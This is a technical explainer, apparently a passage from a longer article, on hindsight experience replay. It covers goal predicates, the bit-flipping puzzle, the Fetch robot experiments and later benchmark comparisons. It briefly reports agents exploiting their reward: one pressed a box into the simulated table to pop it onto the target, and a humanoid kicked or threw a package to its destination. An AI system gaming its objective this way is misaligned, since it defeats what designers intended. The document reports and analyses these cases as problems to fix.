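# Hindsight goal relabeling: learning goals that are either met or not met

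## Goals that are met or not met, and why they are hard to learn

Hindsight goal relabeling is a technique in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program (the agent) learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. It applies to tasks where an attempt either reaches its goal or does not. All failures at such a task earn the same score, so an agent that only fails cannot tell from its rewards which attempts came close. Relabeling replaces the goal in the record of a failed attempt with something the attempt did achieve, recomputes the rewards, and trains the agent on the altered record. The best-known version, hindsight experience replay (HER), dates from 2017. Matthews, Jackson and colleagues (2026), in *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once*, still call it the "ubiquitous method" for relabeling goals with yes-or-no rewards.

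### States, actions and Q-values

A state s describes the situation at one moment, such as the joint angles of a robot arm and the positions of the objects on the table. The agent picks an action a, such as a small movement of the gripper, and the environment moves to a next state s′ with probability $p(s' \mid s, a)$. This step is called a transition, and the agent receives a reward r, a single number, for each one. The environment is deterministic if the same action in the same state always leads to the same next state, and stochastic otherwise. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy, which in the simplest case is a function $a = \pi(s)$. An episode is one attempt, from a starting state to a cut-off.

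The quantity to maximize is the discounted return, the sum of rewards from time t onward with later rewards counting for less:

$$R_t = \sum_{i=t}^{\infty} \gamma^{\,i-t} r_i$$

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1, usually just below 1. The Q-value of an action is the return to expect after taking it and following the policy from then on:

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[R_t \mid s_t = s,\ a_t = a\right]$$

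An agent that had the Q-values of the best possible policy, written Q\*, would need nothing else, since it could take the highest-valued action in every state. Those values satisfy the Bellman equation:

$$Q^{*}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{s'}\left[\, r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^{*}(s',a') \right]$$

The value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best next action, averaged over the possible next states.

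Q-learning turns this equation into an update rule. After each transition, it moves the current estimate Q(s, a) slightly towards the target $r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$. The reward and next state in the target come from experience, and the maximum comes from the current estimates. The update doesn't depend on why the agent chose a, so Q-learning can learn about the best policy from actions that another policy chose, such as an older version of the agent or a random one. This is called off-policy learning. It also allows the learner to keep a replay buffer, a store of past transitions from which it repeatedly draws random batches. Deep Q-networks (DQN), which replace a table of Q-values with a neural network, train this way. Relabeling also depends on off-policy learning, because a relabeled record always comes from an agent that was pursuing a different goal.

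### Goals as predicates

Most later work uses the formal setting from *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017). Each goal $g$ has a predicate $f_g(s)$ that returns 1 if state $s$ satisfies the goal and 0 if it does not. The task is to reach any state where the predicate returns 1.

Take a robot that has to push a box to a target. The goal is a point in space, and the predicate checks whether the box lies within a tolerance ε of it:

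$$f_g(s) = \left[\, |g - s_{\text{object}}| \le \varepsilon \,\right]$$

The square bracket equals 1 when the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise. Plappert, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2018), in *Multi-Goal Reinforcement Learning*, set ε at 5 cm in a suite of simulated robot-arm tasks. For a robotic hand that turns a block to a target orientation, they allowed an error of 0.1 radians, a little under six degrees. The predicate for the box does not depend on where the arm ends up.

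A goal can also specify only part of the state. If the state is a point (x, y) on a plane and the goal is a value g for x alone, then $f_g((x,y)) = [x = g]$, and every point on the vertical line x = g satisfies the goal.

Relabeling also needs an achieved-goal map m, which takes a state and returns a goal that the state satisfies, so that $f_{m(s)}(s) = 1$ for every s. For the box, m(s) is the box's position. For the point on the plane, m((x, y)) = x. In the software that Plappert and colleagues released, each observation includes the commanded goal (the one the agent was given when it acted) as "desired_goal" and the output of m as "achieved_goal". The software also exposes the reward function, so a learner can recompute the reward for any other goal.

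The reward follows from the predicate:

$$r(s,a,g) = -\left[\, f_g(s') = 0 \,\right]$$

The agent receives a reward of −1 for every step that ends outside the goal and 0 for every step that ends inside it. This reward is sparse because it is the same almost everywhere and changes only when the agent satisfies the predicate. Arriving sooner still gives a higher return. With γ = 0.98, the value used by Andrychowicz and colleagues, an agent that never arrives gets a return of −1/(1 − 0.98) = −50, while one that arrives with its eleventh action and stays there gets about −9.1. But the advantage of shorter routes appears only in experience that includes an arrival.

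### One policy for many goals

Swapping goals helps only if the agent can pursue more than one. The method therefore requires a goal-conditioned policy π(s, g), which takes the state and the goal as inputs, and goal-conditioned Q-values Q(s, a, g).

The idea goes back to Kaelbling (1993), in *Learning to Achieve Goals*, which presented an algorithm for goals that change while the agent is running. A delivery robot that gets a new destination after each drop-off is the natural case. In a companion paper, *Hierarchical Learning in Stochastic Domains*, Kaelbling defined the central quantity, DG\*(s, a, g), as the expected number of steps from s to g when the agent starts with action a and acts optimally afterwards. It is 0 when s = g, and otherwise

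$$DG^{*}(s,a,g) = 1 + \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, \min_{a'} DG^{*}(s',a',g)$$

This is the Bellman equation again, with steps to minimize instead of rewards to maximize. The paper also contains the precursor to relabeling. After a single action, the learner can update its estimate for every possible goal, whichever one the agent was pursuing, because the update depends on s, a and s′, and the goal matters "only for bookkeeping purposes". Kaelbling found that with these all-goals updates, the algorithm learned to reach changing goals with a tenth of the data that ordinary Q-learning required.

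A table of this kind can become very large because it has an entry for each combination of state, action and goal. A world of 10,000 states and four actions, with every state a possible goal, needs 400 million entries. Each goal also has its own entries, and Kaelbling noted that updating the entries for other goals does not speed up learning for the current one. *Many-Goals Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes earlier work on all-goals updating as mostly confined to small problems that used tables.

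*Universal Value Function Approximators* (Schaul, Horgan and colleagues, 2015) replaced the table with a single function, typically a neural network, that takes both the state and the goal as inputs. Nearby goals tend to have similar values, so the function can give sensible estimates for goals that were not used in training. These estimates are less reliable for goals that differ more from the training goals. In a small grid world, Schaul and colleagues trained on a random half of the states as goals and got useful behaviour on the other half. When they trained on goals in three rooms of a four-room maze and tested on goals in the fourth, the policy scored about 24%, where 0% is random behaviour and 100% is optimal. They chose not to address where goals come from or how to represent them.

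Kaelbling's method stored separate entries for each goal, so learning about one goal did not change the estimates for another. In a network shared across goals, an update for one goal also shifts the estimates for its neighbours, so learning about uncommanded goals may affect the estimates for the commanded one. Computation still limits how many goals a learner can use. Matthews and colleagues found that a learner that relabels every transition with each of 512 goals in a video-game environment ran 264 times slower than their own network, which outputs values for all the goals in one pass.

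### Why learning stalls

Suppose an agent has never met any goal it was pursuing, so every transition in its buffer has a reward of −1. If the Q-value is the same number c for every state and action, the Bellman equation becomes c = −1 + γc, which gives c = −1/(1 − γ), or −50 when γ = 0.98. This constant solution fits all the data. Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat derive the general form in *Reward function and initial values*: if the reward is always r, every Q-value converges to r/(1 − γ). No action then looks better than another, and further training on the same buffer only brings the estimates closer to −50.

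A table learner can explore sensibly before its values settle. Matignon and colleagues point out that if the initial estimates lie above the flat level, each visit to a state lowers its value, so untried places look better and the agent searches systematically. If the estimates start below the flat level, the agent keeps returning to familiar places, a behaviour they call "moving round in circles". A reward of −1 per step with estimates that start at 0 leads to systematic search. Koenig and Simmons, in *The Effect of Representation and Knowledge on Goal-Directed Exploration with Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms*, proved that either a penalty for each action or a suitable choice of starting values is enough to make goal search by Q-learning tractable. So an agent can learn from a sparse reward in a world small enough to search thoroughly, because it eventually reaches the goal and Bellman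 updates then carry the goal's value back to earlier states.

Such goals are hard to learn when there are too many states to explore. Andrychowicz and colleagues illustrate this with a row of n bits, where each action flips one bit and the goal is a random target pattern. An episode lasts n steps, so it visits at most n + 1 of the 2ⁿ patterns. With 13 bits, the most that DQN could solve from the sparse reward alone, an untrained agent has at best about a one in 585 chance of hitting the target in an episode. With 40 bits, the chance is below one in 25 billion. Andrychowicz and colleagues argue that extra rewards for visiting new states don't help here, because the agent already sees a wide variety of states and there are too many to explore. Optimistic starting values don't help either, since even a systematic search would have about a trillion patterns to cover.

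### What hand-shaped rewards cost

The usual remedy is a shaped reward, which grows as the agent makes progress. One example is the negative squared distance between the current state and the goal, which works right away for the row of bits. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) recommends dense progress rewards for early training when successes are rare. Plappert and colleagues found that a standard learner without relabeling usually did better with distance rewards than with sparse ones.

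The designer now has to get the hints right. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) shows that adding any reward of the form $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$, where Φ is an arbitrary "potential" assigned to states, leaves the best policy unchanged. Without more knowledge of the environment, no other kind of added reward is guaranteed to do so. The guarantee covers only which policy is best, so the designer still has to find a Φ that points the agent in a helpful direction.

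Distance to the goal is often a misleading reward. Matignon and colleagues tried the negative squared distance in a maze of 20 by 20 squares, and the agent got worse after some early trials. Dead ends near the goal scored better than the corridors leading back out of them, so once the agent had entered one it rarely left. Andrychowicz and colleagues tested several distance rewards on simulated pushing, sliding and lifting tasks, and none of them produced a policy that solved any task, with or without HER. In some runs the agent learned not to touch the box, because a clumsy push usually moves it away from the target and so earns less reward than doing nothing. They also attribute the failures to a mismatch between the agent's objective, which was a sum of distances, and the test for success, which was whether the box was within a set radius of the target at the end.

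A year later, Plappert and colleagues, an overlapping team, got HER to learn from dense rewards on similar tasks, though less well than from sparse ones. The earlier failure was therefore probably due in part to the particular reward formulas used. They say the remaining difference arises because a function of distances and rotations is harder for a network to fit than the distinction between success and failure, and because a dense reward pushes the policy straight toward the target when it may be better to get a proper grip first.

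Rewards that work on hard manipulation tasks tend to be elaborate. Andrychowicz and colleagues cite one for stacking two bricks that had five terms, each of which needed careful weighting, and remark that designing such a reward may be little easier than scripting the behaviour by hand. Automating reward design has not removed the problem. *RDA* (2026), a paper on automated reward design, describes a simulated humanoid that had to push a package to a destination. Under rewards written by people, and under rewards from an earlier automated system, it succeeded by kicking or throwing the package. A bare goal predicate would not have prevented this, because a kicked package that lands on the target also satisfies it. The predicate does spare the designer the work of specifying progress. According to *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL* (2026), many recent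 robotics projects train on the success signal alone, while others put considerable effort into denser rewards.

### Replaying a miss as a hit

Relabeling keeps the sparse reward and changes the goal. Andrychowicz and colleagues explain it with ice hockey. A player shoots at the net and the puck passes to the right of it. A standard algorithm learns little beyond the fact that this sequence of actions does not score. But the same shot would have scored if the net had stood further to the right. So the learner keeps the record of the shot, replaces the commanded goal with a hindsight goal, the place where the puck went, and recomputes the reward. The step that brought the puck there now earns 0 instead of −1. The record remains accurate because the player's target affected the puck only through the swing, and an off-policy learner can use actions taken in pursuit of a different goal. Because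 the buffer now contains two different rewards, the Q-values are no longer flat, and a goal-conditioned network can generalize from that spot to spots nearer the net.

Someone must still choose which hindsight goal to use, since any position the puck passed through could serve. A position may also be the wrong goal to learn if the player needs the puck to cross the line at speed. Chance causes a deeper difficulty, because the learner picks the substitute goal after seeing the result. If the puck bounced off another player's skate, the replay pairs the shot with the spot where the puck ended up, and that one record contains no evidence that the same shot would nearly always have gone somewhere else.

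## Running hindsight experience replay, step by step

HER is an addition to an existing learner. Andrychowicz and colleagues start from an off-policy algorithm such as DQN. They add a reward function that can score any transition against any goal, and a rule that picks hindsight goals from a finished episode. Their simplest rule picks a single goal, $m(s_T)$, which the last state of the episode satisfies. Training then repeats this loop:

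1. Sample a commanded goal g and a starting state.
2. Act until the cut-off. At each step the policy receives the current state and g and picks an action, with some random noise so that the agent explores.
3. Store every transition with the commanded goal, as the tuple $(s_t, a_t, r_t, s_{t+1}, g)$.
4. Pick one or more hindsight goals from the episode. For each hindsight goal g′, recompute the reward and store a copy, $(s_t, a_t, r'_t, s_{t+1}, g')$. The states and the action stay as they were.
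5. Draw random batches from the buffer, which now mixes originals and copies, and update the networks as if every tuple were ordinary experience.

In each training cycle of their robot experiments, Andrychowicz and colleagues ran 16 episodes of 50 steps, then made 40 updates on batches of 128 transitions from a buffer of a million. They ran 10,000 cycles, for a total of 160,000 episodes. They clipped the Q-value targets to the range from −50 to 0 because no return can lie outside it when γ = 0.98.

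An implementation can also store only the original transitions and swap goals as it draws each batch, giving each sampled transition a hindsight goal with a set probability. Plappert and colleagues set this probability to 0.8, which gives the same share of hindsight goals as storing four relabeled copies per original.

### Why the copies are valid

A transition records that action a in state s led to s′. That outcome came from $p(s' \mid s, a)$, which does not contain the goal. The goal affected which action the agent took and nothing after that. The reward for g′ follows from s′ and the goal predicate, so the learner can compute the target

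$$r(s,a,g') + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a',g')$$

This is the same target Q-learning would have computed if the agent had taken that action while pursuing g′, because the update does not depend on why the agent took the action.

The argument holds only if the goal tells the agent what to achieve and has no physical effect of its own. In the simulated robot tasks, the goal is a coloured marker that nothing can bump into. A real hockey net stops the puck, so moving the net would change where the puck goes, and a record relabeled with a new net position could describe something impossible.

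It also requires a learner that can use data far from its own behaviour. Plappert and colleagues point out that replayed actions normally come from a slightly older version of the policy, so they resemble what the current policy would do. A relabeled action, however, may be one that the current policy would never take for the new goal. The target above still works because only a comes from the record, while a′ is the learner's own best choice for g′. A target that summed the rewards of several recorded steps would need a correction, because it would include later actions that the agent chose for the old goal. On-policy methods learn only from the current policy's own actions, so they cannot use the relabeled copies directly.

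One-step targets slow learning. Deep Q-learners usually compute their targets with a target network, a copy of the Q-network that changes more slowly. Each update of that copy passes information about a success back by only one step. Plappert and colleagues noticed that early in training, learning speed was often proportional to how frequently they updated the target network.

The argument holds fully only if s and a determine s′. If s′ also depends on chance, the target can be wrong. A later section covers this case.

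### A four-bit episode by hand

Take the row of bits from the previous section with n = 4, and number the bits 1 to 4 from the left. The episode starts at 0000 and the commanded goal is 1110. An untrained agent flips bits 2, 4, 2 and 1, passes through 0100, 0101 and 0001, and ends at 1001. It has missed the target, and the final-state rule supplies 1001 as the hindsight goal. The buffer receives eight tuples, each in the order state, action, reward, next state, goal:

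| Step | With the commanded goal | With the hindsight goal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0000, flip 2, −1, 0100, 1110) | (0000, flip 2, −1, 0100, 1001) |
| 2 | (0100, flip 4, −1, 0101, 1110) | (0100, flip 4, −1, 0101, 1001) |
| 3 | (0101, flip 2, −1, 0001, 1110) | (0101, flip 2, −1, 0001, 1001) |
| 4 | (0001, flip 1, −1, 1001, 1110) | (0001, flip 1, 0, 1001, 1001) |

Apart from the goal, only one number differs between the columns: the last reward on the right is 0.

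That number is enough for learning to start. Suppose the learner keeps a table in which every Q-value has settled at −50, and each update replaces an entry with its target. The tuples on the left give −1 + 0.98 × (−50) = −50, so nothing changes. The last tuple on the right gives 0 + 0.98 × (−50) = −49. If the learner then replays the right-hand column backwards, step 3 gives −1 + 0.98 × (−49) = −49.02, step 2 gives −49.04 and step 1 gives −49.06. For the goal 1001, the recorded action now has a higher Q-value than the alternatives in all four states.

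The action the table recommends isn't always the better one. The agent wasted two moves by flipping bit 2 and flipping it back, and the table now recommends starting that detour from 0000. This error is corrected the first time the agent tries flip 4 at 0000, which leads to 0001, where the table already holds a value of −49. The update gives −1 + 0.98 × (−49) = −49.02, which is higher than −49.06, so the table stops recommending the detour. The resulting route combines parts of two episodes, though neither episode followed it in full.

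All the entries for 1110, the commanded goal, are still at −50, because a table stores each goal's values separately. A network can do better because the same rule, flipping a bit that differs from the target, works for all 16 goals. Relabeled episodes provide examples of that rule, and whether it carries over to 1110 depends on how the network generalizes.

### From 13 bits to 50

With n bits, an episode can visit at most n + 1 patterns. That is 0.17% of all possible patterns for 13 bits, and less than four billionths of one percent for 40 bits.

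Andrychowicz and colleagues used mostly the same training settings for the bit-flipping task as for the robot, so 160,000 episodes is a reasonable basis for estimating how often an untrained agent would reach the target by luck. With 13 bits, it would reach the target in at most about 270 of those episodes. With 20 bits, it could expect to reach it about three times. With 40 bits, the chance of reaching it even once in the whole run is about six in a million.

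HER raised the limit for DQN from 13 bits to 50, which fits this arithmetic. At 50 bits there are about 10¹⁵ possible targets, so the agent can have practised on only a tiny fraction of them. It must have learned something close to the general rule, and it did so with a small network that had one hidden layer of 256 units.

The puzzle suits HER unusually well because every action changes the achieved goal, the outcomes are deterministic, and the same rule works for every target. It is still used as a test. *Adaptable Hindsight Experience Replay for Search-Based Learning* (2025) adds HER to a learner modelled on AlphaZero, in which a neural network guides a tree search, and tests it on several problems, including a 50-bit version of the puzzle. The number of hindsight samples, which also changes the ratio of original to relabeled data, affected performance most.

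### The robot experiments of 2017

The main experiments used a simulated Fetch robot, an arm with seven joints and a two-fingered gripper. Its actions are continuous movements, so the learner cannot list them all and pick the one with the highest Q-value. Andrychowicz and colleagues therefore used deep deterministic policy gradients (DDPG), an off-policy method with two networks. The critic estimates Q-values, and the actor learns to output actions with higher estimated Q-values.

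There were three tasks:

- **Pushing.** The robot moves a box to a target on the table, with its fingers locked so that it cannot grasp.
- **Sliding.** The robot hits a puck so that it slides along a slippery table and stops at a target beyond the arm's reach.
- **Pick-and-place.** The robot lifts a box to a target between 10 and 45 cm up in the air.

An episode counted as a success if the object ended within 7 cm of the target for pushing and pick-and-place, or within 20 cm for sliding. The sliding tolerance is generous, because the targets lay in a square 60 cm wide and a circle with a radius of 20 cm covers 35% of it. A robot that always stopped the puck in the middle of the square would succeed about a third of the time.

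Andrychowicz and colleagues ran each method with five random seeds. DDPG alone solved none of the tasks. They also tried DDPG with a count-based exploration bonus of α/√N, where N is the number of times it had already met a situation. They defined a situation as the position of the box relative to the target, rounded to a grid. They searched over eleven bonus sizes and four grid sizes and reported the best combination. With the bonus, DDPG made some progress on sliding and none on the other two tasks. With HER, DDPG solved pushing and pick-and-place almost perfectly. It also solved sliding almost perfectly when the hindsight goals came from later points in the same episode, a choice that a later section compares with others.

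Two of the tasks had help beyond the sparse reward. For pick-and-place, the team started half of the training episodes from a single recorded state in which the gripper already held the box, because they could not train a policy otherwise. They later found that they could drop this aid if some of the targets lay on the table. In pushing, the agent learned to press the box into the simulated table so that contact forces popped it out onto the target. The team stopped this by penalizing overlap between objects.

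HER trains a policy for many goals, but a user may care about only one. Andrychowicz and colleagues repeated the experiments with the same target in every episode. HER still did much better than DDPG alone, but it learned more slowly than when the targets varied, so they advise training on many goals even if only one matters.

**Shaped rewards.** The previous section described how distance rewards failed on these tasks with or without HER. The rewards had the form

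$$r(s,a,g) = \lambda\,|g - s_{\text{object}}|^p - |g - s'_{\text{object}}|^p$$

With λ = 0 the agent pays for its distance from the target after each step, and with λ = 1 it earns the progress made during the step. These objectives are closer than they look. Write $d_t$ for the distance at time t raised to the power p. If the episode has no cut-off, the return for λ = 1 is

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t (d_t - d_{t+1}) = d_0 - (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t d_{t+1}$$

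The agent cannot change $d_0$, and the rest is the return for λ = 0 multiplied by 1 − γ, which is one fiftieth. Both versions therefore rank policies in the same order, so the experiment tested fewer distinct objectives than formulas. The team also tried rescaling the distances, clipping large ones, and adding a term that drew the gripper towards the object, but none of it worked.

**A physical robot.** The team then ran the pick-and-place policy on a real Fetch arm, using a separate network to estimate the box's position from a camera image. The policy succeeded in 2 of 5 trials because it had trained on exact positions and was not robust to small errors in the estimate. After the team retrained it with random noise (standard deviation 1 cm) in its observations, it succeeded in 5 of 5.

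Five trials is very few, since a policy that works 60% of the time has about an 8% chance of succeeding five times in a row. The controller placed a box at the estimated position in a simulator, ran the policy there, and sent the simulated joint angles to the arm, so the policy couldn't detect changes in the real box's position as the arm moved. The trials therefore show that movements learned in simulation can work on hardware, but not that the policy can react if the real box slips.

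### Where the same tasks stand now

OpenAI released the tasks as open-source software together with an implementation of HER, and researchers still use them to compare methods. The released versions use the 5 cm tolerance for every Fetch task and don't use the recorded grasp. Plappert and colleagues also added tasks for a robotic hand and an easy task in which the gripper only has to reach a point. They warn against drawing conclusions from the easy task alone, because even partly broken programs sometimes learn it.

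*GCHR* (goal-conditioned hindsight regularization), by Lei, Yang and colleagues (2025), keeps HER but changes how the actor learns. It adds two regularization terms, which are penalties that each pull the policy towards some preferred behaviour.

Hindsight self-imitation regularization (HSR) rewards the policy for repeating recorded actions under the hindsight goal:

$$L_{\text{HSR}} = -\log \pi(a_t \mid s_t, g')$$

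In the four-bit episode, this term would raise the probability of flip 1 at 0001 when the goal is 1001. It would also raise the probability of the wasted flip 2 at 0000.

Hindsight goal regularization (HGR) works on the commanded goal g. It samples K goals that the episode achieved, asks a delayed copy of the policy, $\bar\pi$, how it would act for each of them, and averages the answers:

$$\pi_{\text{prior}}(a \mid s, g) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \bar\pi(a \mid s, g'_k)$$

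The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from this average to the policy, $L_{\text{HGR}} = D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_{\text{prior}} \,\|\, \pi(\cdot \mid s, g))$. It is large when the policy gives little probability to actions that the average favours. The thought is that an action that leads to places along the way may also lead towards g. The actor then maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}\left[Q(s,a,g)\right] - \alpha L_{\text{HSR}} - \beta L_{\text{HGR}}$$

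with α = 1 and β = 0.2 as the default weights.

The theory behind HGR is weaker than its results. It assumes that any two states that satisfy the same goal can reach each other and are about equally well placed to reach other goals. The sliding task breaks this assumption, because a puck at rest beyond the arm's reach and a puck gliding through the same spot have very different futures. Lei and colleagues also prove that HGR covers at least as many actions as HSR, but they count every action the policy gives any probability. Their learner is soft actor-critic (SAC), a relative of DDPG with a randomized policy that normally gives some probability to every action, so the theorem has little practical value. The better evidence is that HGR contributed more than HSR in their experiments with one term removed.

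In the GCHR paper's main comparison, GCHR succeeded on 60.5% of pushing episodes, compared with 10.2% for DDPG with HER. The success rates were 35.4% and 15.3% on pick-and-place, and 75.5% and 23.4% on a task that brings the hand's fingertips to target positions. GCHR scores 99.5% on pushing after training elsewhere in the paper, so 60.5% cannot be its final level. The gap probably arises because GCHR learns faster. According to the paper, GCHR needed about 4,000 training samples to reach 45% success on pushing, while DDPG with HER needed over 6,000.

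Plain HER does learn the task with longer training. In *ACDC*, Wang, Ren and colleagues (2026) trained for 100,000 episodes and averaged success over the last fifth of the run. Their method adds to HER a schedule that favours varied episodes early on and later shifts towards episodes that ended near the commanded goal.

| Task | DDPG | DDPG with HER | ACDC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push a box | 9% | 99% | 100% |
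| Pick-and-place | 7% | 88% | 100% |
| Hand: fingertips to targets | 0% | 54% | 72% |
| Hand: turn and place an egg | 0% | 22% | 69% |
| Hand: turn a pen | 0% | 18% | 28% |
| Hand: turn and place a block | 0% | 4% | 25% |

DDPG's 9% success rate on pushing probably reflects no skill. If the box and the target both land at random in a square 30 cm wide, as in the 2017 experiments, an untouched box already lies within a 5 cm tolerance of the target 7.5% of the time, and within a 7 cm tolerance 14% of the time. Andrychowicz and colleagues discarded such starts, but in a benchmark that keeps them, even a method that never moves the box succeeds a few percent of the time. The 10.2% that Lei and colleagues report for HER on pushing is barely above that baseline.

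Scores for the same method also vary widely between papers. SAC with HER gets 11% on pick-and-place in the comparison by Lei and colleagues and 87% in the one by Wang and colleagues. In *Managing Action Preconditions in Neuro-Symbolic RL*, Oswald, Deuser and Bräunl (2026) report about 97%, with a stricter tolerance of 2 cm and after only about 250,000 steps, or 5,000 episodes of the usual length. Training budgets, settings and versions of the task evidently matter as much as many of the proposed improvements, so a gain over HER means little unless the HER baseline was trained under equally favorable conditions. Oswald and colleagues also found that a hand-written rule for when to close the gripper cut training to about 100,000 steps, so much of the remaining difficulty seems to be discovering how to grasp the object.

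HER depends on the agent touching the object by chance. If the gripper never touches the box, the box stays in the same position throughout the episode. Every hindsight goal then equals the starting position and every recomputed reward is 0, so the relabeled record is as uninformative as the original.

This may be what happened in *Enabling Option Learning in Sparse Rewards with Hindsight Experience Replay* (Romio, da Silva and Melchiades, 2026), which added HER to a hierarchical learner that has to learn several sub-policies and a rule for switching between them. On the reaching task, HER raised the success rate from 0% to 100%. On pushing, with the 7 cm tolerance of 2017, the learner scored 11% with or without HER, about what an agent could score by leaving the box alone.

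Romio and colleagues then added copies in which the box sits where the gripper later went, along with a reward for bringing the gripper and box together. Success rates rose to as much as 90% on pushing, 84% on sliding and 42% on pick-and-place, although the box started from the same place throughout each training run. These copies change the recorded position of the box as well as the goal, so they contain states that the physics never produced. The argument that relabeled transitions are valid therefore does not cover them.

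Longer tasks are harder still. In *VADAR*, Saxena, Goel and colleagues (2026) tried SAC with HER on a multi-stage manipulation task from the LIBERO benchmark, starting from a policy trained to copy demonstrations. Success stayed close to its starting level, even when they supplied a suitable goal state for each stage in turn or a learned representation of the stages. The test covers one task and comes from a paper that proposes a competing method. Still, Saxena and colleagues offer a plausible reason, which is that researchers have mostly tested HER on reaching, pick-and-place and mazes, where any state the agent reaches is a reasonable goal.

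## Deciding what counts as reaching a goal

The learner uses the goal predicate to recompute the reward for every relabeled copy in the buffer, so a poorly chosen predicate distorts them all. Whoever writes the predicate has to decide which parts of the state must match the goal, how closely, and whether a brief match is enough.

### The whole state or part of it

The simplest choice is to treat every state as a goal, so that m(s) = s. *OGBench* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2024) does this in a benchmark for offline learning, where the learner has a fixed set of recorded trajectories and cannot act while training. The recordings contain no rewards or commanded goals, so every training goal comes from relabeling. The benchmark has eight types of environment, 85 datasets and six reference learners. In some environments, a point, a four-legged "ant" or a humanoid must navigate a maze, and a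 few of the mazes contain random teleporters. In others, a robot arm rearranges cubes, opens drawers or presses buttons to solve a puzzle. Each task has five test goals, and the score is the average success rate across them.

*Offline Reinforcement Learning with Universal Horizon Models* (2026) tests learners on the benchmark's single-task version, which relabels a whole dataset for one fixed goal. The reward is minus the number of unfinished subtasks, so in a puzzle with 24 buttons, a learner gets some credit for each correct button.

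Park and colleagues chose full-state goals because such goals require no knowledge of the task. The benchmark's tests for success are looser than the goals the learner trains on. In the cube tasks, only the positions of the cubes count, and in the mazes, only the location of the agent or of the ball it dribbles.

Vélez García, Cazorla and Pomares (2026), in *Goal Sets, Not Goal States*, list what the state contains in the task with one cube:

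| Part of the state | Numbers |
|---|---|
| Joint positions and velocities | 12 |
| Gripper position, direction, opening and contact | 7 |
| Cube position | 3 |
| Cube orientation | 6 |

The test for success uses three of these 28 numbers. Suppose the robot sets the cube down, then takes 20 steps to draw back its arm, and the last state becomes the hindsight goal. The transition that sets the cube down earns 0 if the goal is the cube's position, but −1 if the goal is the whole state. With the whole state as the goal, nearly all the steps of the retreat also earn −1, so with γ = 0.98 the state with the cube in place has a value of about −16 instead of 0. If the hindsight goal comes from a moment when the arm was moving, the agent also has to reproduce the speed of every joint.

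Exact matching also treats similar outcomes as different. Two attempts that leave the cube in the same spot will practically never agree in all 28 numbers, so neither counts as reaching the goal made from the other's recorded state. The network can link the two outcomes only by generalizing.

Defining a goal by only some features of the state can make it too easy to meet. If the goal specifies only the cube's position, it counts as met even when the gripper is still holding the cube or the cube is resting on the wrong face. The designer also has to know before training starts which features matter.

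### How close is close enough

The state a hindsight goal is taken from meets that goal exactly, so relabeling produces a success however small the tolerance is. The tolerance determines how many other steps also count as successes.

Suppose a robot nudges a box 3 cm and the box's final position becomes the relabeled goal. With a tolerance of 5 cm, the box satisfied that goal from the start, so every recomputed reward is 0 and the agent learns nothing about pushing from the relabeled data. With a tolerance of 1 cm, the early steps earn −1 and the later ones 0, so the agent can learn that the nudge mattered. A larger tolerance makes the commanded goal easier to reach by chance, but it can make much of the relabeled data useless early in training, when the agent barely moves anything.

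An experiment in *On the Benefit of Optimal Transport for Curriculum Reinforcement Learning* (2023) fits this account. A point has to come within a set distance of a goal in a square 18 units wide, and this tolerance ranges from 0.05 to 18. A point placed at random meets a given goal about once in 41,000 tries when the tolerance is 0.05, while a point at the centre meets every goal in the square when it is 18. HER improved the final success rate most when training used random goals with a tolerance of 0.05 from the start.

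Training can also vary the tolerance. *Curiosity-Driven Multi-Criteria Hindsight Experience Replay* (2019) cites work by Fournier and colleagues that varied it through a curriculum, a planned sequence of training tasks. Plappert and colleagues suggest making the tolerance an input to the value function, so that one network could learn values for strict and lenient versions of a goal.

The tolerance must be in the same units as the numbers the learner compares. The OGBench cube task allows an error of 4 cm, but its observations give positions in tenths of a metre, so the threshold is 0.40. Angles can't simply be subtracted, because 359° and 1° differ by 358 numerically but are only 2° apart. Vélez García and colleagues represent an angle as the point (cos θ, sin θ) and measure the straight-line distance between two points, which is $2\sin(|\Delta\theta|/2)$. A tolerance of 20° then becomes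 0.347.

### A brief match or a lasting one

Andrychowicz and colleagues counted a bit-flipping episode as a success if the target pattern appeared at any step, but judged robot episodes by where the object was at the end. OGBench ends an episode as soon as the agent reaches the goal.

Whether reaching the goal ends the episode matters when a puck slides over the goal position and out of the robot's reach. If the episode continues, the learner's target value for the transition that brings the puck onto the goal position is 0 + 0.98 × (−50) = −49, because the robot can never bring the puck back. If the episode ends there, no later rewards follow and the target value is 0, the best possible. The agent therefore learns to make the puck stop at the goal position when the episode continues, but only to make it pass over that position when reaching the goal ends the episode.

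A designer who needs the puck to stop can let the episode continue after the puck reaches the goal, or add the puck's speed to the goal. An agent trained on episodes that end as soon as the puck reaches the goal may fail a test that checks the puck's position at the end of a full episode, even if it learned its training goal perfectly.

### Goal-Set Hindsight Relabeling

Vélez García and colleagues avoid fixing the features before training. In their method, Goal-Set Hindsight Relabeling (GS-HER), an achieved state "certifies" every goal set that contains it, so one state can satisfy many goals. If the robot reaches a state with the cube at some spot and the arm raised, it has reached both the set of all states with the cube at that spot and the set of all states with the arm raised that way.

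A goal now has two parts. The reference state g gives the desired values. The query q is a list of zeros and ones, one for each coordinate of the state, with at least one 1. A coordinate marked 1 has to match g, and a coordinate marked 0 can take any value. The goal set is

$$\mathcal{G}(g,q) = \{\, s' : q \odot s' = q \odot g \,\}$$

where ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. Exact equality is too strict for continuous values, so the method uses a masked distance, the average squared difference over the coordinates marked 1:

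$$d_q(s',g) = \frac{1}{|I|}\sum_{i \in I} (s'_i - g_i)^2$$

Here I is the set of coordinates that q marks 1, and |I| is how many there are. The predicate is

$$f_{g,q}(s') = \left[\, d_q(s',g) \le \epsilon_q \,\right]$$

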